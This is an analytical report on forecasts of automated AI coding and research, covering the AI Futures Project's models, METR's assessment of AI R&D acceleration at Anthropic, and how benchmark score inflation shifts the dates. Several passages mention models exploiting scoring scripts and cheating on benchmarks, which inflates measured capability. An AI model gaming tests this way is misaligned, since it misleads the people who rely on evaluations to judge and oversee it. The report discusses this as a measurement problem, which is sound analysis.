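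The AI Futures Project later showed how much each input contributes to the gap between the two forecasters. Lengthening Kokotajlo's present doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moves his AC date from June to October 2028. Then raising his required horizon from 1 work-year to Lifland's 125 work-years moves the date to December 2029.

A 125x increase is seven doublings, which take 14 months in total, or 2 months each. At that rate, cutting the requirement from three years to one saves about 3 months rather than 6, and a 4x discount on the starting horizon adds about 4 months. These figures are probably slightly low if doublings keep getting shorter, because the doublings just above a one-year horizon would take longer than the average of the seven.

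Inflation delays the forecast more if it has grown recently. If scores were accurate 24 months ago and are now 2x too high, the true doubling time would be 4.8 months instead of 4. In Kokotajlo's settings, each extra half-month of doubling time delays automated coding by about 4 months, so the slower growth would add about 6 months to the 2-month delay from the lower starting horizon.

Kokotajlo and Lifland differ on the required horizon because Kokotajlo thinks an AC can be less reliable and that its tasks take people less time. They also count the time differently for work that many people do in parallel. Their estimates differ by a factor of 125, which is three times the largest discount in the earlier comparison of benchmarks with real work. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, thinks even a three-year horizon is far longer than an AI needs before coding stops being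 the main constraint on research.

### METR's model without a time horizon

Kwa also thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to support such a sensitive parameter. In his tests, changing the factor for each doubling moved the AC date from 2028 to 2049. He described an alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use a time horizon as one of them.

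Kwa's model predicts f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, directly from effective compute:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E½ ÷ E)^v)

E is effective compute, E½ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises. If AI can do a share f of the tasks, people do only the rest, so their labour goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as far. This speed-up is 2x if AI can do half the tasks and 100x if it can do 99%, though adding labour has diminishing returns, as in the AI Futures Model.

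| Main input | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50%, a speed-up of 1.33x to 2x |
| Growth in software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Growth in computing power | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slower |
| Growth in human labour | 2x a year until 2029, then 10% a year |
| Rise in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5x to 67x |
| β, how much harder improvements become | 0.3 to 1 |

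Kwa calls these educated guesses and spent only about 15 hours on the model. He made it conservative by ruling out superexponential growth and keeping automation below 100%, but its median date for 99% automation is still 2032. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

A calculation by hand comes close to Kwa's median. With the growth rates in the table, effective compute rises 13x a year (5 × 2.6). At the middle of the range for the speed of automation, going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes 5.7 years, which gives September 2031. The calculation leaves out the feedback from automation, which would bring the date forward, and the later slowdown in the growth of computing and staff, which would push it back.

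Kwa's model drops the time horizon, but benchmarks still influence it. His figure for software efficiency growth, 5x a year, is close to the 6x that Ho and colleagues derived from the ECI. At 3x, the rate they had earlier found from text prediction, the hand calculation reaches 99% automation 17 months later than at 5x. An error in the estimate of today's automation matters about as much, since starting from 25% instead of 50% adds 15 months.

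The largest uncertainty is how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. In the hand calculation, the two ends of Kwa's range for this input put 99% automation about 3 and 8 years away. METR suggests estimating the input from repeated uplift studies, or from time horizons with a correction for the gap between benchmarks and real work. The second option would bring the discount back into the model. There is also little history to test the estimates against, because AI automated hardly any AI research before 2025.

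### Measuring uplift instead

In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he would rather extend a trend in coding uplift than one in time horizons, if the data existed. On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a version of its model that can do this. The forecasters had become dissatisfied with time horizons because nobody knows which horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and because they disagreed about superexponential growth.

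The update includes a simple version of the calculation. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the quantity that grows is the gain, U − 1. If the gain doubles at a steady rate, then

months = doubling time × log₂((U* − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

Kokotajlo puts today's uplift (U) at 2x, the uplift at which an AC has arrived (U*) at 20x, and the doubling time at 5 months. That leaves log₂(19) doublings, or about 4.2, which take 21 months and put the AC around May 2028. His April median, based on the time horizon, was mid-2028.

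The forecasters give uplift the most weight mainly because the required uplift is much less uncertain than the required horizon. The full model implies an uplift of 32x at the AC. Kokotajlo uses 20x because the full model doesn't account for companies being able to use AI labour less efficiently than human labour. Using 32x instead adds only 3.5 months. Uplift also seems to grow more steadily with effective compute than the time horizon does, so the forecast depends less on whether growth is superexponential.

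The starting uplift is where the estimates spread out. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two values.

| Coding uplift today | Basis | Months to 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | Geometric mean in Anthropic's internal survey, April 2026 | 13 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 1.7x | Researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labour | 24 |
| 1.5x | Illustration | 26 |
| 1.2x | Upper figure from METR's developer trial | 33 |
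| 1.04x | Lower figure from the same trial | 44 |

A discount should apply to the gain, which is the uplift minus 1, and not to the uplift. Halving a 2x uplift would leave 1x, which means no help, and the formula would never reach an AC. Halving the gain leaves an uplift of 1.5x and adds one doubling, or 5 months. Going from Anthropic's 4x to METR's 1.2x divides the gain by 15 and adds about 20 months.

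A survey of engineers isn't affected by contamination or by models exploiting scoring scripts, but engineers can misjudge how much time they save. METR's first trial found that developers overestimated how much AI was helping them. Anthropic's staff were also judging their own company's product, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the staff's estimates were probably too high. Kwa added that AI lets people do many low-value coding jobs they would otherwise have skipped. The extra code may make engineers feel more productive without replacing much of the work they did before.

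The figures from METR's follow-up trial have the opposite bias, as explained earlier, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. The true figure probably lies between the survey's and the trial's, but that still leaves a range of 31 months in the table. By comparison, a 4x discount on the time horizon adds only about 4 months in Kokotajlo's April settings.

### How fast uplift is growing

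The doubling time for uplift comes mostly from two Anthropic surveys. Staff reported a median uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and a geometric mean of 4x with Claude Mythos Preview, which they had been able to use since late February 2026. The gain (uplift minus 1) rose 12x, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings in about 7 months, or a doubling time of 2 months.

The forecasters thought this was too fast, because Mythos Preview was well above the long-run trend of Anthropic's models on the ECI. They estimated when a model that good would have arrived on that trend and used that later date instead, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who believed the gain was growing more slowly.

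This use of the ECI reverses the usual effect of inflated scores. If contamination or shortcuts raised Mythos Preview's ECI, the model was closer to the trend than it seemed, and the correction was too large. The true doubling time would then be nearer 2 months, and the AC would arrive earlier than forecast. With an uplift of 2x today, the AC would arrive in 15 months if the doubling time is 3.5 months, and in 8.5 months if it is 2 months.

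Overestimates in the surveys matter more if they have grown. Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2x, compared with the 4x that staff reported in April, so he was already dividing their gain by at least 3. If staff overstated the gain by 3x in both surveys, the doubling time would still be 3.5 months. But if the first survey was accurate and the true uplift in the second was 2x, the gain doubled only twice, and the doubling time would be 6.3 months. The AC would then be 27 months away instead of 21.

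The two surveys may not be comparable. The first figure is a median from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean, so the apparent growth could partly reflect who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers. An error in this doubling time matters less than the same error in the time horizon's doubling time, because only 4.2 doublings remain and each month added to the doubling time adds about 4 months to the wait.

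In the full model, the forecaster enters today's uplift and its doubling time, and the simulation calculates how much effective compute an AC needs. The doubling time shortens as the AC approaches, because the model's automation curve would level off slightly above 100%, which lets AI eventually do every coding task. Long before the AC arrives, the trend is close to a steady exponential, so the simple formula is a good approximation.

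### Revenue, and why the three dates agree

The third method extends the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the level the forecasters think a company with an AC would earn. Revenue has grown about 10x for every 15 points on the ECI, which is rising by about 15 points a year. Anthropic's revenue grew about 10x a year for several years, but the forecasters expect this to slow and use 5x to 7x as their present rate.

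Revenue is harder to inflate than test scores, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Nobody knows how much a company with an AC would earn. If the required revenue were 10x higher, the date would be 14 to 17 months later at those growth rates.

The model uses the ECI here to connect revenue with progress in AI, so steady inflation has little effect on the date. If the ECI always rises a fifth faster than real ability, the score that corresponds to the required revenue will be too high, but the projected growth in the ECI will also be too fast, and the two errors cancel. A recent burst of inflation would make the date too early, because the link between revenue and the ECI would still come mostly from older, less inflated scores, while the projected growth would come from the inflated ones.

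The three methods gave similar dates for the AC, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The AI Futures Project says the forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but may have steered towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift values.

The three methods share authors, and they also share projections of computing power, staff and algorithmic progress. Each method sets only the effective compute that an AC needs, and the projections turn that requirement into a date. An error in the projections would therefore move all three dates together. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the update, thought the combined forecast was too confident. He lowered its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

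## Forecasts from the measured pace of progress

The AI Futures Model extrapolates a measured quantity until it reaches a threshold. Forecasters can also compare the speed of AI progress with a reference, such as a scenario written in advance or a company's own record, and use that pace to forecast a date.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027 put dates on its predictions, so its authors can check how much of the predicted progress has happened. If AI has made three-quarters of it, the pace is 75%, and each milestone should take 1 ÷ 0.75 times as long as the scenario allowed:

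date = April 2025 + months the scenario allowed ÷ pace

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the figure at roughly 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which metrics they included and how they combined them. They calculated that an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo added that 60% would mean early 2028.

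Both dates fit the formula if the scenario reaches an AC after about 20 months, in December 2026. This is plausible because the scenario's superhuman coder, a stricter milestone, arrives in March 2027. The table applies the formula to each figure.

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Top of the August range | February 2027 |
| 75% | Kokotajlo's central figure in August | June 2027 |
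| 70% | Bottom of the August range | August 2027 |
| 65% | First grading | October 2027 |
| 60% | Kokotajlo's slower case | January 2028 |
| 17% | Uplift alone in the first grading | January 2035 |

Uplift here means how much AI speeds up AI research. The grading combines it with benchmark results, data-centre construction, company revenue and public awareness of AI. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. Uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while leading AI companies' revenue had reached 80%. The forecasters replied that revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

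Without the benchmarks, the pace falls to 48.5%, the average of the uplift and revenue figures. That puts the AC in September 2028, more than ten months later than a pace of 65% does. If revenue has caught up fully and uplift has stayed at 17%, the average is 58.5% and the date is February 2028. Weighting the two figures equally is arbitrary, and the uplift figure may be too low because the forecasters have lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. Part of the shortfall therefore existed before the scenario began.

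The pace may also have risen between the two gradings because the list of metrics changed. In August, the forecasters dropped the scenario's mid-2025 benchmark predictions and its late-2025 predictions about computing power. They said their biggest error was in predicting public awareness, and wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of it.

Growing inflation would make the pace look too fast. Suppose a benchmark measure should have doubled four times by now under the scenario but has doubled three times, which is 75% of the predicted pace. If one of those three doublings was inflation, the true pace is 50%, and the forecast date for the AC moves from June 2027 to August 2028. If benchmarks make up only half of the average and the other half stays at 75%, the pace is 62.5% and the date moves to December 2027. The scenario's predictions were of scores, though, so they may already allow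 for some inflation.

Kokotajlo gave this method little weight. In August, he set his AC date one month earlier than his model's date because of it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, used Anthropic's past as the reference. METR staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees.

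In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks from those benchmarks, and how much the AI agents had spent on them. METR also saw data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and merged code. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x, and its staff disagreed among themselves.

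The main public evidence is that progress on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, has accelerated 1.9x since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

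The size of the acceleration depends on which models METR counts. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7x. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump on an otherwise steady trend.

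*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other companies, so Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, or its earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If it was 20% below normal, measuring against the normal rate would reduce 1.9x to about 1.5x, even if every score were accurate.

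### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. A better training method can therefore raise the growth rate even if AI does none of the research.

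Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

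Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research is close to METR's 1.9x. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2x, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the report's indicators, which supports the 1.9x only to the extent that the indicator doesn't depend on the same benchmark scores. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July.

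### Could inflated scores produce the acceleration?

The effect of score inflation on the 1.9x ratio depends on when the inflation arose. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 AECI points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after, which are round numbers chosen to match the ratio.

| Inflation in the scores | True gain before, per year | True gain after, per year | True acceleration |
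|---|---|---|---|
| None, or the same number of points in every model | 10 | 19 | 1.9x |
| Grows by 2 points a year throughout | 8 | 17 | 2.1x |
| Grows by 3 points, all since October 2025 | 10 | 16 | 1.6x |
| Grows by 6 points, all since October 2025 | 10 | 13 | 1.3x |
| Grows by 9 points, all since October 2025 | 10 | 10 | 1x |

If inflation has grown steadily, the true acceleration is higher than the measured one, because the false gain makes up a larger share of the earlier, slower period. Inflation exaggerates the acceleration only if it grew faster after October 2025. For the acceleration to fall from 1.9x to 1.3x, about a third of the past year's measured gain would have to be false.

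Six points is a lot of inflation for an index that averages many benchmarks. On the benchmark in the earlier ECI example, a model with a capability of 150 should score 72%. Six extra index points would raise that score to 90%, and every benchmark in the index would need a similar increase. If only a third of the benchmarks were inflated, each would need about 18 extra index points, which would raise the 72% to 99%. Contamination of one or two benchmarks therefore can't explain the whole acceleration, though it could account for a small part.

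Shortcuts could have a broader effect, because a model that learns to exploit scoring scripts can do so on many benchmarks. Companies also have to decide how to score runs where a model cheats, and this choice changed GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon at least 24-fold. If Anthropic's newest models cheat more and its benchmarks detect less of it, the AECI would rise faster than the models' ability.

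METR could look for some of these problems using sample tasks and spending records. Its summary lists three main reasons it might have overstated the acceleration: causes other than AI, the AECI's focus on tasks that a computer can check, and the unusually low growth before 2025. Neither contamination nor cheating is on the list. The focus on checkable tasks matters most for a forecast, because models did poorly on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update.

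METR also says the estimate may be too low, because some growth rates have risen further recently and AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact. Naam interprets OpenAI's and Google's internal data as suggesting that the estimate may be too high.

### Evidence that doesn't use benchmark scores

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than METR does. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, those using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual productivity doesn't translate directly into company-wide progress.

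METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It thought a staff survey in that report provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put that figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If the new code took twice as many lines to do the same work, the increase would be fourfold. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

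Doubling researchers' output less than doubles the pace of progress. If better algorithms make up half of progress, as AI 2027 assumed, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithmic progress must be 2.4 times as fast. Kwa's minimum is therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but alone it supports only the lower part of METR's range.

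Revenue growth has also accelerated. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing by 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's by 10x, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share increased. That can happen even if neither company's growth rate changes, so revenue is weak evidence of a sudden change in the pace of research.

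### The AI Futures update of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR had measured 0.9x of extra speed and attributed about 80% of its estimated acceleration to AI. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, adding this to the baseline speed of 1 gives about 1.7.

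In November, the forecasters judged this speed-up to be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, they had found reality running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Both findings can be true, because the August grading averages progress on many metrics since April 2025, while the November comparison uses only the current speed-up from AI. But AI's contribution to research had lagged furthest behind the scenario in the August grading. Part of the change may come from the forecasters' switch from their own estimates of uplift to a figure derived mainly from benchmark growth.

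The update forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary. Each method depends on different evidence.

| Method | Date of SAR | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x speed-up | Median February 2027 | METR's estimate, mostly from benchmark scores |
| AI's research taste, extended at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 | Benchmark scores |
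| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier | Benchmark scores, with staff self-reports for the December date |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 | Theory, assuming that software progress can keep accelerating without more hardware |
| Levels of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 | Anthropic's ratings of its own research tasks |
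| Staff productivity gains, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff self-reports |

The methods that don't use benchmark scores give dates of late 2027 and mid-2028, later than most of the others. Some of that gap is unrelated to inflated scores, because neither method accounts for automation speeding up later progress. Both methods also have weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research AI was leading, and staff may overestimate their own gains. However, the forecasters think that assuming exponential growth in uplift may be too conservative.

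### How filtering produces February 2027

The earliest date comes from a method that magnifies any error in METR's figure. The forecasters ran the AI Futures Model with its existing inputs and kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that speed by then.

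Runs that unusual tend to be extreme in other ways too. In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. METR didn't measure research taste, so this estimate comes from filtering the runs on the speed-up. The P-Zero evaluation of Claude Opus 5 gives the estimate some independent support.

The result also depends on how quickly the speed-up grew. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because the speed-up had been growing more slowly in the remaining runs. From 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November, the gain from AI (the speed-up minus 1) rises from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. If the true speed-up in November were 1.24x, the gain would double about every 23 months.

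METR's low estimate implies an AI speed-up of 1.24x. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be 0.24. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year. The low estimate would therefore not have been surprising, and the forecasters would have had little reason to change the dates they gave in August, when Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

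### What a slower pace does to the date

The research-taste method allows a more direct check because it assumes that progress stays at its recent pace. Its dates of July and September 2027 are 8 and 10 months after the update. If the recent pace is 1.9 times the old pace, the remaining distance is about 15 to 19 months of progress at the old pace. Dividing that distance by a slower pace gives the second column of the table.

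The starting point is also lower in the third column. If the past year's scores exaggerated the gain, AI's research taste today may be lower than the forecasters think. At 1.3x, the past year brought 7 months less progress, measured at the old pace, than at 1.9x, so the remaining distance is 7 months longer.

| True pace since October 2025 | SAR if only the pace changes | SAR if today's research taste is also lower |
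|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | July to September 2027 | July to September 2027 |
| 1.4x, METR's figure with other companies included | October to December 2027 | February to May 2028 |
| 1.3x, METR's low estimate | November 2027 to January 2028 | April to July 2028 |
| 1x, no acceleration | February to June 2028 | January to May 2029 |

Using METR's low estimate delays the forecast SAR by about 4 months if it changes only the pace, and by 9 or 10 months if it also lowers the starting point. Even with no acceleration, this method forecasts an SAR by mid-2029. That result depends on how close the forecasters think AI's research taste already is to a top researcher's. The taste evaluations behind their view are new and cover few kinds of task.

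METR's report still shifted the forecasts by more than any row of the table. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Lifland's median for an SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

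thezvi puts an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks that forecasters should have updated months earlier, on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress, and asks them, "Are you this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph?"
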